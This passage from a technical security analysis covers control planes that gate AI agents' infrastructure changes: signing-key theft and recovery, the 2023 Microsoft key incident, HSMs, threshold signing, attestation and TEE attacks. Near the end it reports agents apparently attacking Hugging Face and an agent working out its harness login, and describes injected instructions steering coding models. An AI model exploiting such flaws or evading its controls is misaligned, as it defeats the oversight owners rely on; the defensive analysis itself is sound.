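| Revocation service | Hide a new epoch from brokers, or advance it constantly to block all work | The need for a certificate | A test certificate from an old epoch still works, or valid ones fail | Replace the key and set an epoch above any number used |
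| Ledger | Sign a second version of the history | Entries under roots that witnesses have signed | Two signed roots that no consistency proof connects | Start a new tree from the last witnessed root |
| Validator | Cast that validator's vote | The other votes, human approvals and policy rules | Votes that the validator has no record of casting | Remove the key from the admission service's list |
| Human approver | Approve changes as that person | Other approvers, validators and policy rules | The person receives notice of an approval they did not give | Remove the key and issue a new device |
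| Identity provider | Create credentials for any identity, including the broker's | Conditions the target checks separately, such as the caller's network | Credentials in use that the provider never issued | The provider retires the key and cancels everything signed with it |

The broker has two rows because its two secrets give a thief different powers. If the owner used one key for both jobs, a thief who stole it would gain both powers. The owner of a cloud deployment usually does not hold the identity provider's key, and depends on the cloud company to protect and replace it.

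Emergency access adds another kind of key. In He and Yu's design, an operator can sign an override, which the broker checks against a set of administrative keys. Anyone who steals one of those keys can bypass the admission service, within the limits of the emergency policy.

### Theft of the admission service's key

Suppose a thief copies the admission service's private key and forges a certificate to open port 22 on sg-01 to the whole internet. The thief chooses a new nonce and a validity period covering the next ten minutes, then fills in the current policy version (12) and revocation epoch (7), which an agent can read from any genuine certificate it has received. A compromised agent can also read the state of the firewall, so the thief can record that in the forged certificate too.

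All eight of the broker's checks pass. The signature is valid, the request matches the contract, the nonce is new and the firewall has not changed. The proxy compares the port with the one in the contract, but the thief wrote the contract, so both are port 22.

An operator who notices the attack might advance the epoch to 8, but the thief can write 8 in the next forgery. The policy version gives no more protection, because the thief can write that in too.

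To stop the forgeries, every broker must stop accepting the old public key. When a leak of signing keys is suspected, He and Yu respond by revoking pending certificates and rotating the keys used for execution, but neither step would stop this thief. They say elsewhere that a stolen admission key must be replaced. But their broker loads the public key from a local store, and they do not describe how an owner would change it on every broker during an attack.

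A recovery could go as follows:

1. Remove the old public key from every broker, and from any other program that checks certificates.
2. Send each broker a harmless test certificate signed with the old key, and confirm that it refuses.
3. End any cloud sessions that began with a forged certificate.
4. Rebuild the admission service on a clean machine and generate a new key there.
5. Give the brokers the new public key and resume work.

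No agent can make changes between the first step and the last. This outage is needed to rule out forgeries, because a broker that accepted both keys during the changeover would still accept those made with the old key.

The other thefts are easier to contain:

| What the thief has | What it allows | Does a new epoch stop it? | What else the owner must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unused certificate | The approved change, once, before the certificate expires | Yes, within seconds | Nothing |
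| One validator's key | One vote on each contract | No, it only cancels certificates already issued | Make the admission service reject the key |
| One AWS credential from the broker | Any action in the credential's scope, for up to 15 minutes | No | End the session at AWS |
| The admission service's key | Any change the broker's role permits | No | Make every broker reject the public key |

The security validator's key is worth more than the other validators' keys, because a thief who has it can also veto urgent repairs.

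The owner can also make the admission key less powerful by having the broker verify the human approvers' signatures itself, so that a thief would need their keys as well. The certificate in He and Yu's original design contains the validators' votes and the approvers' signatures, but the broker checks only the admission service's signature. The certificate in their later broker design leaves out the votes and approvals. The broker would also need its own fixed rule for which changes need approval, such as "every firewall change requires two human signatures". Otherwise the thief could label a change as low-risk and claim that it needed no approval.

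The admission service could also record each certificate in the ledger when it issues it, and the broker could refuse any certificate that isn't recorded there. Someone who stole the key would then also need a way to write to the ledger before they could use a forged certificate. The lookup would add one database query to each request.

### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, an espionage group that investigators link to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group had a private key Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft used the key to sign tokens, the digital passes that let people into their accounts, so the group could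 use it to make tokens of its own.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer signing keys by hand and infrequently, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no system to warn staff that a key was too old. The 2016 key therefore still worked more than two years after its planned retirement. The Board concluded that automatic replacement or alerts about ageing keys would have made the key invalid by 2023.

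The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun to list its consumer and business keys at one shared address. It had not properly updated the software that checked tokens to tell the two kinds of key apart. As a result, some applications, including email, accepted a consumer key for business and government accounts.

A control plane could fail in the same way if its brokers' key store also contained the public key of a test environment's admission service. He and Yu's certificate has an issuer field, but none of the broker's eight checks uses it. Each entry in the store should state which issuer and environment the key belongs to and what it may sign, and the broker should check all of these.

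The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the attack when it noticed unusual access to its mailboxes on 15 June, a month after the earliest known break-in. Its alert used a log that came only with a more expensive licence, which the British victims did not have. Microsoft first suspected compromised devices or stolen credentials and took ten more days to trace the problem to the key. (The Board's dates conflict, since it also reports that Microsoft invalidated the key two days before identifying it.) The Board thought Microsoft could probably have caught or stopped the attack by looking for tokens that its own systems would not have generated. A control plane could run a similar check against the admission service's list of issued certificates.

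Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It later admitted that it had found no dump containing the key. It also lacked the logs to determine when the theft happened.

This uncertainty makes recovery harder, because a thief who can still use the same route can steal the replacement key too. Microsoft issued its new keys from a different system that it considered safer. It also cleared stored data in other services so that credentials derived from the old key would stop working. The owner of a control plane should likewise look for programs that store the result of an earlier signature check.

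### Generating, rotating and destroying keys

*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) sets out NIST's general advice in a draft of Revision 6. Revision 5 remains in force until NIST completes Revision 6.

They suggest using a private signing key for at most about one to three years and then destroying it. They call these periods rough guidelines and favour shorter ones for more critical processes. The main concern is unauthorised access to the key rather than a mathematical attack, and such access is more likely over two years than over one.

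Rotation limits how long a stolen key remains useful if nobody notices the theft. If a thief copies a key at a random moment, the key has 18 months left on average under a three-year schedule and 45 days under a 90-day schedule. For a key that can authorise any infrastructure change, the shorter schedule is better if software performs the rotation. Barker and Barker warn that frequent changes by hand can expose keys, and that short periods can be counterproductive where mistakes during the change could cause an outage. Microsoft's experience supports the warning, although abandoning rotation, as Microsoft did in response, was worse than the problem.

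The admission service should generate its key where it will use it, so that no other copy exists. Each broker must get the public key by a route that an attacker can't alter, because an attacker who can substitute their own public key doesn't need to steal the private one. Barker and Barker also require proof that the new key's owner holds the private half, which the admission service can give by signing a test message.

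The admission key doesn't need a backup. If the owner loses it, agents have to wait until the owner creates another, but no data is lost. A backup would also be a second copy that someone could steal.

A routine rotation can avoid an outage by letting the keys overlap:

1. Generate the new key and add its public half to every broker.
2. Confirm that each broker accepts a harmless test certificate signed with it.
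3. Switch the admission service to the new key.
4. Wait until the last certificate signed with the old key has expired, then make the brokers reject the old public key.
5. Destroy the old private key.

The fourth step is easy to forget, because everything keeps working without it. If each entry in the brokers' key store has an expiry date, the old key stops working automatically. The owner then needs a warning well before that date, because a missed rotation would block every agent.

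Destroying a key takes more than deleting the file that holds it. According to Barker and Barker, deletion may leave the data recoverable, and a key that stays in memory for a long time can leave traces there. Copies may also survive in backups, virtual-machine snapshots and crash dumps.

The owner should keep the old public key for as long as anyone might need to check old ledger entries. It belongs in a separate list that investigators use and brokers never consult.

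Barker and Barker treat all data signed with a stolen key as suspect, because the thief could have signed any of it. A signature keeps some value if another mechanism has protected the data since before the theft. For example, if outside witnesses signed a control plane's ledger root in March, the certificates under it existed by then, so a thief who took the key in May cannot have forged them. This evidence is much less useful if the owner can't date the theft, as Microsoft couldn't.

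### What a hardware security module does and does not prevent

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that uses a private key without releasing it. The admission service sends it a certificate, or a hash of one, and the HSM returns a signature. Without an HSM or something similar, the key is held in the admission service's memory, where an attacker who breaks into the machine can copy it and use it anywhere. He and Yu's broker holds its key in memory too, because it signs its records with an ordinary software library.

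An HSM prevents keys from being copied, but an attacker who controls the admission service can still have it sign a certificate for port 22. The request comes from the right machine with the right login, and an ordinary HSM cannot evaluate firewall rules.

The owner should retire the key after any break-in at the admission service, even if nobody could have copied it from the HSM. During an hour of access, the attacker could have obtained thousands of signatures on certificates for later use. Each could carry a validity period next month and a guess at the epoch and policy version by then. The drift check would stop certificates whose target had changed, but many firewall groups stay the same for months. Brokers can also refuse any certificate whose validity period ends more than, say, 20 minutes in the future, which forces an attacker to choose in advance when each certificate will be usable.

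The HSM can help detect misuse if it keeps its own count of signatures. If it has made 1,204 signatures since Monday and the ledger holds 1,200 certificates for the same period, someone needs to explain the other four. The administrators of the admission service should not be able to reset the count.

Some HSMs can run small programs supplied by their owner. Such a program could check the human approvers' signatures before it signs, so an attacker who had compromised the admission service would also need the approvers' keys. The program would then be part of the trusted computing base.

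### Splitting the key among three signers

Another way to survive a break-in is to require approval from two of three admission services. In the simplest version, each service has its own key and the broker checks for two signatures. Threshold signing achieves the same with one public key and one ordinary signature, so the broker does not have to change.

It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. Suppose the private key is 42, and all arithmetic wraps around at 97. (Real keys are numbers of about 76 digits.) The owner picks a random slope, say 17, and uses the line

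f(x) = 42 + 17x

The three services receive the shares f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93. The first two can recover the key as 2 × 59 − 76 = 42, and any other pair can use a similar formula. A thief who has only the 59 learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is consistent with that share for some slope.

If the services actually recovered the key to sign something, one machine would briefly hold all of it. Threshold signing avoids this. The signature scheme in He and Yu's prototypes, Ed25519, computes the main part of a signature as

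z = r + ck

Here k is the private key, r is a fresh random number, and c is a hash that depends on the certificate. If the first two services have shares k₁ and k₂, then k = 2k₁ − k₂, and each service can compute its own part:

z₁ = r₁ + 2ck₁
z₂ = r₂ − ck₂

Adding these gives r₁ + r₂ + ck, which is a normal signature with r = r₁ + r₂. Neither service has seen k. Real protocols add steps to stop a dishonest service from choosing its random number after seeing the other's.

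The services can also refresh their shares without changing the public key. They add a second line that passes through zero, such as 5x, which turns the first two shares into 64 and 86. These still give 2 × 64 − 86 = 42. A thief who stole the old 59 and later steals the new 86 gets 2 × 59 − 86 = 32, which is the wrong key. The thief therefore has to steal two shares between one refresh and the next. Barker and Barker mention frequently updated shares as a remedy for the traces a key leaves in memory.

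Each service must check the policy, the evidence and the votes for itself before it signs. If the second service signs whatever the first one sends, an attacker needs to control only the first. With independent checks, an attacker who controls one service can't forge a certificate. The attacker can't block work either, because the other two services can still sign.

The arrangement adds little if one administrator runs all three services, since a thief with that person's password can collect every share. The same is true if the services share a cloud account or install the same malicious update. Splitting the key would still protect against a single leaked backup or a failed machine, but those risks don't justify the extra complexity. The owner should put at least two of the services under different people, in different accounts.

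### Separate roles in The Update Framework

Developers of software updates faced a similar problem years before AI agents. A thief with the key that signs a program's updates could install malicious software on every computer that uses the program. The Update Framework (TUF), a design from around 2010, divides the work among four roles with separate keys:

| Role | What it signs | What a thief with only this key could do | Closest match in a control plane |
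|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Replace all the other keys, if the thief has enough root keys | The list of public keys that brokers accept |
| Targets | Hashes of the genuine files | Approve a malicious file, but computers ignore it until the snapshot and timestamp roles include it | Policy releases |
| Snapshot | Which versions belong together | Very little without the timestamp key | Policy version and contract format |
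| Timestamp | A frequent statement of what is current | Hide new updates until other signed files expire | Revocation service |

The timestamp key must sign often, so it sits on a machine connected to the internet, where an attacker is most likely to steal it. TUF therefore gives it little power. The root keys have the most power but rarely sign anything, so their holders can keep them offline. A new list of trusted keys usually needs signatures from several root keys.

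A root list would get a new admission key to the brokers. Suppose version 5 of the list contains the stolen key. Two of three root holders sign version 6, which contains a new key. Each broker then fetches version 6 and no longer accepts version 5. If every list expires after a day, a broker that an attacker has cut off from the network stops working within a day. A day is a long time during an attack, so the operator still needs a direct way to stop each broker.

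Root holders may also be asleep when someone discovers the theft. The owner can give on-call staff a separate key that can remove public keys from the list but can't add any. A thief with that key could cause an outage but could not authorise a change.

TUF also deals with an attack on version numbers. If components reject any policy release with a lower number than the last, a thief with the policy key can sign a release with the highest number the field can hold, and components will then reject every later release. When TUF replaces a stolen timestamp or snapshot key, computers discard the version numbers they stored under the old key. A control plane can do the same for policy releases when a new root list replaces the policy key. An attacker still can't bring back an old policy, because the old releases are signed with a key that components no longer accept.

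TUF can keep its most powerful keys offline because software releases can wait for a person to fetch a key from a safe. But an admission service has to sign within seconds of the last approval, so its key must be both powerful and online. Separate roles make a stolen admission key easier to replace, but the owner still needs the other defences to make the key harder to steal and less useful to a thief.

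## Hardening the machines and code that are trusted

Keys, certificates and ledgers all depend on the trusted programs running as their authors intended, on machines that no attacker controls. For example, splitting the admission key among three signers does not help if one bug lets an attacker into all three machines.

He and Yu assume that their broker runs in a "secure, isolated execution environment", such as an AWS Nitro Enclave or a private network segment in Kubernetes. These protect against different attackers. A Nitro Enclave is a small virtual machine that even an administrator of its host machine can't log in to. A private network segment limits which machines can connect to the broker, but an administrator of the broker's own machine could still copy the signing key from memory. He and Yu tested the broker on ordinary rented Linux machines.

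### Replacing "hardened" with claims that can be checked

Vendors use the word "hardened" for almost any configuration. An owner can replace it with six narrower claims:

| Claim | What to check | He and Yu's broker prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Little code | Lines in the program and in everything it depends on | 4,200 lines, without tests or dependencies |
| Few interfaces | Every route by which outside data enters | Two ways to send a request, plus the AWS proxy and the Kubernetes webhook |
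| Memory safety | The programming language, and any code that switches off its checks | Go |
| Isolation | What else runs on the machine, and who can log in | Assumed |
| Known build origin | Whether an independent build from the same source gives an identical file | He and Yu plan to publish the source |
| Prompt patching | Versions in use, and the delay before installing a fix | Go 1.21 and Kubernetes 1.28 |

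Memory-safe languages prevent errors such as writing past the end of the space set aside for input. C allows such writes, so an attacker who sends an overlong input to a C program may overwrite neighbouring data and take control of the program. Go checks for these writes and stops the program if one is attempted. Rust, the language of Zhang's kernel for personal computers, also prevents these errors, except in blocks of code that a programmer has marked "unsafe". Zhang reports no unsafe blocks in the kernel's core pipeline, which anyone with the source can confirm by searching for the word. Memory safety does not prevent logic errors, such as a broker failing to compare the port with the certificate.

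The last row of the table shows why the owner should ask for version numbers. The Go and Kubernetes projects had stopped releasing security fixes for these versions by the end of 2024, before He and Yu published their results in June 2026. This hardly matters in an experiment, but an owner who copied the setup would start with known flaws.

### What the 4,200 lines leave out

The broker's line count covers only the code that He and Yu wrote. The broker also needs the following:

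| Outside the count | What the broker uses it for | What a flaw could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Go's compiler and standard library | Building the program and checking signatures | Forged certificates |
| Client libraries for AWS and Kubernetes | Sending requests to the target | Stolen credentials or altered requests |
| PostgreSQL, on a database service run by AWS | Storing used nonces and signed records | A second use of a certificate |
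| Linux and Kubernetes | Running the broker and separating it from other programs | Theft of the signing key |
| The cloud's identity service and access rules | Creating credentials and refusing other callers | Changes that bypass the broker |

PostgreSQL alone has more than a million lines of code, and Linux has tens of millions, although any one machine uses only a fraction of them. The broker's own code is therefore well under 1% of the code that could break the certificate guarantee. He and Yu say that they trust the database, the execution environment and the target's access controls, but a reader who sees only the broker's line count would underestimate how much code must be trusted.

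The count is still useful. Those 4,200 lines are new, and nobody else has tested them, whereas PostgreSQL has had decades of heavy use. An owner could replace the database with a small program that only stores nonces and refuses duplicates. But it would have to survive crashes and keep three copies of the broker consistent, which is easy to get wrong, so PostgreSQL is probably the safer choice. The owner could cut the trusted code more easily by removing one of the two request interfaces, giving the broker its own machine, or leaving out tools that the broker never uses.

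### What a proof of the code costs

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, and its proof is the best-known example of formal verification of a working system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved, with software checking each step, that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. A consequence is that the kernel has no memory errors of the kind described above.

The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The work took about 20 person-years. About 11 of those went into the proof itself, and the rest went into methods and tools that other projects could reuse. At 11 person-years for the kernel, proving the broker's 4,200 lines would take about five. This estimate is rough because the broker is simpler than a kernel in some ways but depends on a database and cloud services whose behaviour is hard to specify.

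The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of hand-written assembly were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by checking the compiled program against the C code. Zhang points out that the proof still doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware.

A proof also can't correct a bad specification. If the drift check's specification omits the machines that sg-01 protects, even a fully verified broker will miss a newly attached payroll database.

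Zhang calls the kernel in *Right to History* "verified", but offers only proof sketches and tests as evidence and leaves machine-checked verification to future work. An owner who sees the word should ask what was proved, which software checked the proof, and whether the proof covers the version in use. For most control planes, the sensible candidates for proof are the small parts that everything else depends on, such as the code that parses a contract and compares it with the request.

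### How remote attestation works

Even a perfect proof is useless if the machine runs a different program. Remote attestation gives the owner signed evidence of which software a distant machine has loaded. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how it works on the AMD processors that Omega uses. (All three work for Confidential.ai, a company named after the technology.)

SEV-SNP is AMD's trusted execution environment for virtual machines. It encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key withheld from the hypervisor, the cloud company's software for running virtual machines. When the virtual machine starts, a separate security processor on the AMD chip computes a hash of its initial contents, called a measurement. On request, the security processor signs a report containing the measurement. The signing key comes from secrets set in the chip during manufacture, and a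 chain of certificates links it to AMD. AMD thus vouches that the report came from a genuine chip, but not for the software that was measured.

Omega, the system that Bodea and colleagues built for agents on rented machines, extends this to everything the agent depends on:

1. The AMD chip measures a small program called the trusted monitor before the virtual machine starts.
2. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads the rest of the platform. Omega measures each part and compares it with an expected hash stored in the monitor. If they differ, start-up stops.
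3. The platform checks a similar report from the graphics processor that runs the language model.
4. The user sends a nonce. The AMD chip signs a report covering the monitor's measurement, the nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's report and a hash of a new public key.
5. The user checks the report and uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection.

The nonce stops an attacker from presenting an old report, and the public key ties the report to the connection. For each later task, Omega measures the input, the policy and the result, and combines these with stored measurements of the agent and the model. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds and attesting the model took 15.6, but Omega can reuse those results. Attesting the input and output added about 0.2 seconds to each task.

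A control plane could use attestation to protect its keys. A key store, or an HSM that supports attestation, would accept requests from the admission service only after checking that the service's attestation report contains the expected measurement. An attacker who installed an altered admission service would then get no signatures.

### Why an attested program can still be wrong

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is trustworthy. If somebody builds a backdoor into the admission service, its report will still be genuine and will contain the backdoored program's hash. Asad and colleagues point out that whoever checks the report has to know which measurements belong to trustworthy software. The owner therefore needs a list of approved hashes, each linked to source code that somebody has reviewed.

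The measurement also describes the program only as it was when it started. If an attacker exploits a bug an hour later and takes over the running program, the next report will contain the same hash. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as measured once it has passed the check, and they do not defend against its later compromise.

Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, an automated proof tool, to prove that a user who accepts Omega's report has a secure connection to a genuine Omega instance. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports work correctly. AMD's chips can divide a virtual machine into privilege levels, and Omega's design uses these to keep agents away from the trusted monitor and the policy engine. The prototype lacked this separation, and the evaluation also ran without the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimated that the separation would add at most 0.03%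 to the running time, but they did not test whether it would hold against a hostile agent. Omega removes the cloud company's operating system from the TCB, but its own trusted platform uses Linux, so the TCB still includes a large operating system.

Another weakness is that attestation may not establish which machine is answering. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a common way to combine attestation with an encrypted connection. The research found that an attacker could divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. None of the seven tested ways of tying the attestation report to the connection prevented this. Omega uses its own protocol, but its proof also establishes only that some genuine instance is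 answering, not which one. A broker that needs to reach a specific admission service should therefore check that service's own key as well as its attestation report.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

Cloud companies sell TEEs as protection against the cloud company itself. Several attacks published since the autumn of 2025 weaken that claim. They use an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker inserts between the processor and a memory module.

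TEE.fail (October 2025) uses an interposer to observe encrypted data moving to and from memory. Current TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an attacker can infer secrets from repeated patterns. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost under $1,000, and in some cases the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines.

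An attacker with such a key can sign false reports. The attacker doesn't need to touch the owner's machine, because a key extracted from a different server could make a fake admission service look genuine to anyone who accepts any valid chip. Guards at the owner's data centre would not prevent this.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that can discard data on its way to memory, and puts the cost of its parts at $159. When the processor tries to store a new value, the old one stays in place. The old value still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot tell that it is out of date. On Intel's TDX, the counterpart of SEV-SNP, the researchers used this to gain control of protected memory. They then started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate program, so that it passed attestation. This worked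 even in TDX's stronger integrity mode. In the default mode, they could also switch another customer's virtual machine into a debugging state and read it.

The chip makers have mostly replied that such attacks are not their responsibility. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD had already said the same about Battering RAM, an attack on an older type of memory. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies repeated this position for DDRop, that a simple software patch isn't feasible, and that the effect on AMD's chips is more limited.

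The vendors' position is consistent with their documentation, but Asad and colleagues observe that SEV-SNP's threat model treats the company that operates the hypervisor as untrusted and the company that houses the hardware as trusted, although these are usually the same company. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways an attacker could get the brief access DDRop needs.

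*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes endorsement by an organisation as a remedy. It argues that fixing the repeated encryption patterns requires new hardware, and that well-guarded data centres resist interposers better. An owner can rely on that protection only if they know the machine is in such a data centre. They could ask the cloud company for a signed list of the chips in its data centres and reject reports from any other chip. This would stop an attacker from using a key extracted in a private workshop, but the owner would have to trust the cloud company to keep the list accurate.

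### Software attacks on TEEs

Other recent attacks need no physical access, only control of the host machine's software.

StackWarp, a flaw in AMD chips, lets an attacker who controls the host run code inside a protected virtual machine. In one demonstration, the researchers recovered an RSA private key from a single faulty signature. He and Yu's prototypes use a different signature scheme, but an attacker who can run code inside the admission service could make it sign anything. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD released fixes in July and October 2025, before the public disclosure in January 2026. Fixes for some embedded processors were scheduled for April.

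Fabricked, an attack disclosed in April 2026, exploits the circuitry that directs data around an AMD chip. A malicious host can stop the security processor from setting up the table that protects each virtual machine's memory, while the chip still reports that everything is ready. The attacker can then read and change the virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation reports. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD accepted this one as a vulnerability and listed firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software attack that misdirects data through the same circuitry and achieves similar results.

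The hardware therefore needs to be patched promptly too, but on a rented machine only the cloud company can do it. The owner can refuse to use a machine whose attestation report shows old firmware, but even this check can fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which an older generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys. Anyone who has a chip's secret can forge its reports, so the owner should reject that generation altogether.

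A TEE is still worth having as a second barrier for a control plane, because a dishonest administrator or an intruder on the host will find it harder to steal the admission key. But having a TEE is a poor reason to move the control plane to a company or country that the owner wouldn't otherwise trust.

### Flaws and malicious code in components that hold credentials

A secrets manager stores passwords and keys and releases them to authorised programs, much as the broker does. In August 2025 the security company Cyata disclosed flaws in two widely used secrets managers, HashiCorp Vault and CyberArk Conjur. Some let an attacker run code on the server. Many were mistakes in logic, such as treating two versions of a name as different users. Go's memory safety doesn't prevent such mistakes, and both Vault and the broker are written in Go. Security specialists had maintained both products for years,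 so the owner of a new broker should expect it to contain similar mistakes.

An attacker can also put malicious code into a component before the owner installs it. In March 2026 attackers reportedly published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program reach many companies' language models through one gateway. Such a gateway holds the keys for all those services, and every prompt passes through it. In a control plane, the validators' model proxy does this job, so malicious code there could copy the owner's evidence or change a validator's answer.

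Attestation might not reveal the malicious code. If the owner's build system automatically downloads the newest version of each package, it would include the malicious version in the next release, compute the release's hash and add the hash to the approved list. Every machine would then pass attestation while running the attacker's code. Under the replacement test, the build system is in the TCB for every guarantee that the finished program supports, although none of the published lists of trusted components includes it.

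The owner can reduce this risk in several ways:

- Fix the exact version and hash of every package, so that nothing changes without a decision.
- Build each release on two machines with different administrators, and approve it only if the results are identical. This catches a compromised build machine, but not a malicious package that both machines install.
- Remove packages that the trusted programs don't need, along with everything those packages bring with them.
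- Run the build without production credentials or a connection to the internet, so that malicious code has little to steal and nowhere to send it.

Pinning package versions conflicts with patching quickly, because the newest release may contain either an urgent fix or an attack. For ordinary updates, waiting a week or two gives other people time to notice malicious code. When an update fixes a serious flaw, somebody should read the changes and install it at once, which is realistic for ten packages but not for a thousand.

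### When the agent attacks the trusted code

Most published designs assume that the agent may send bad requests but can't break the software that reads them. Zhang, like He and Yu, excludes a compromised kernel or broker by assumption, without explaining what stops an agent from finding a bug and using it to take control of either.

The assumption was reasonable when agents could barely use a command line, but it no longer is. OpenAI concluded that a group of its own agents had probably carried out a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Azure agent that worked out its harness's login procedure had done something milder.

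The owner should plan for an agent that can find and exploit flaws in anything it can reach, even though these cases don't establish that an agent could break a carefully built broker. An agent also has advantages over an outside attacker. It has a legitimate connection to the compiler and the broker, it can send many slightly different requests, and it may be able to read the control plane's source code.

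The programs that first read the agent's requests should have the strictest parsing and the strongest isolation, because they take input directly from the attacker. If the compiler runs in its own sandbox with no keys, an agent that takes it over can do little more than send bad contracts. The agent should never share a machine with the admission service or the broker.

An agent mostly can't carry out physical attacks on TEEs, because it would have to persuade a technician to install the interposer. Software attacks are a greater concern. They require control of the host, which an infrastructure agent may have if its job is to maintain servers. The agent wouldn't have to discover the attack either, since Mior's code is public. An agent's maintenance work should therefore exclude the machines that run the control plane.

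Of He and Yu's tests, the ones with malformed certificates came closest to this threat. A harder test would give a capable model the broker's source code and an isolated copy of the system, and ask it to make a change without a valid certificate. The owner could repeat this test before each release and whenever a stronger model becomes available. It could reveal a bug before an attacker finds it, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the broker is secure, for the reason Anderson gave about penetration testing in 1972.

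### When language models write the trusted code

Owners increasingly have language models write their software, which can include the control plane. Using a model to write the broker does not by itself put the model in the TCB. Unlike the decisions of a model that runs inside the broker, the code is fixed text that people can read and test before anyone runs it. The broker's security then depends on how well they check that code.

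If the same model programs the broker and acts as the agent, both can make the same mistake. Suppose the model works on the false assumption that every program reads the address 010.0.0.0 as 10.0.0.0. It writes the broker's parser on that assumption and later, as the agent, submits a range in that form. If it also writes the tests and reviews the code, neither the tests nor the review will catch the mistake. The calculation for three validators with a common cause of failure applies here too, except that a flaw in the code affects every later request.

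An attacker can also exploit the process, because a coding model reads documentation, bug reports and other people's code, any of which may contain injected instructions. A hidden instruction could lead the model to leave out one comparison, which would look like an ordinary oversight. And models write code much faster than people can review it, so a 4,200-line broker could soon grow to 40,000 lines that nobody has read.

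The owner can use some of the protections that already apply to an agent's proposals:

- People write the specification, and approve every change to it. It should be short enough to read in full.
- The agents that the control plane governs can't change its source code, its tests or its build system.
- Somebody other than the model's user reviews each change to the trusted code, with a fixed limit on the total number of lines.
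- A second implementation, from different people or at least a different model, processes the same random requests, as in the Cedar team's tests, and somebody investigates every disagreement.

Formal proof may benefit most from language models. A small program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, so a model could write both the broker and its proof while staying outside the TCB. If that greatly reduced the effort required for proofs like seL4's, owners could verify far more of their trusted code. A person would still have to read the statement of the theorem, because a model can prove a true theorem that doesn't establish what the owner needs.

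## Planning for the failure of a trusted component

Even well-hardened components fail sometimes, and the owner then depends on the other components to limit the damage. For example, the broker's role limits what a forged certificate can do, and the cloud provider's log can reveal a change missing from the ledger. These protections can fail together if the components share a dependency.

Suppose the policy engine, the broker and the ledger are separate programs with separate keys, but all run on one Kubernetes cluster. The cluster's administrator can load a policy that permits everything, install an altered broker and delete ledger entries. The separation still limits an outsider who breaks into one program, but anyone who steals the administrator's password can compromise all three.

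He and Yu ran all three copies of their prototype broker on one cluster, and the copies shared a private network with the database and the revocation service. The paper describes no other cluster, so the broker probably ran on the same cluster that it changed during the tests. That is fine for an experiment, but in production one approved change could shut down every copy of the broker and remove the normal way to undo the change.

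### Listing what the components share

To find these dependencies, the owner can list who administers each trusted component and what it needs to start and keep running, then look closely at anything that appears more than once.

| Shared dependency | What can fail together | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster administrator | Policy engine, broker and ledger | Run the ledger on another cluster with different administrators |
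| Database | The record of used certificates and the evidence of what happened | Use two databases |
| Cloud account | The broker and the log that would expose it | Send the log to an account that the broker's administrators can't open |
| Company login system | Every console, including the emergency ones | Give emergency accounts a separate way to log in |
| Clock | Expiry of certificates and of stored revocation data | Compare several time sources |
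| Policy release | Every copy of the policy engine | Try each release on a copy that handles no live requests |

The last row describes the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report, which traces the outage to a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied the policy worldwide within seconds, and Service Control, which checked requests against such policies, crashed repeatedly in every region. Google had released the faulty code one region at a time, but the fault stayed hidden until a policy change triggered it. Google says a switch for turning the feature on gradually would have exposed the fault in staging, before it reached customers (ITPro, *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*).

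Some trusted functions have to share a component. In KedgeFlow, He and Yu require a single store for issuing, replacing and using up a permission, because with two stores, one could record a permission as used while the other issued a replacement. The owner should not split this store, and should treat it as a component that can fail on its own.

### Components that fail alone and in pairs

The owner can repeat the replacement test, first with single components and then with pairs. For each case, the owner records what still limits the damage, who would notice and how soon. The six trusted components on He and Yu's original list make 15 pairs. The owner should start with pairs that share an administrator and pairs in which one component is supposed to expose or stop the other.

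For example, an attacker might control both the admission service and the ledger. An agent asks to open port 443 to the private range, and the validators and human operators approve. The attacker instead signs a certificate to open port 22 to the internet. The broker opens port 22 and signs an outcome record. The attacker stores a different certificate in the ledger, for port 443, with the same identifier and nonce as the one for port 22.

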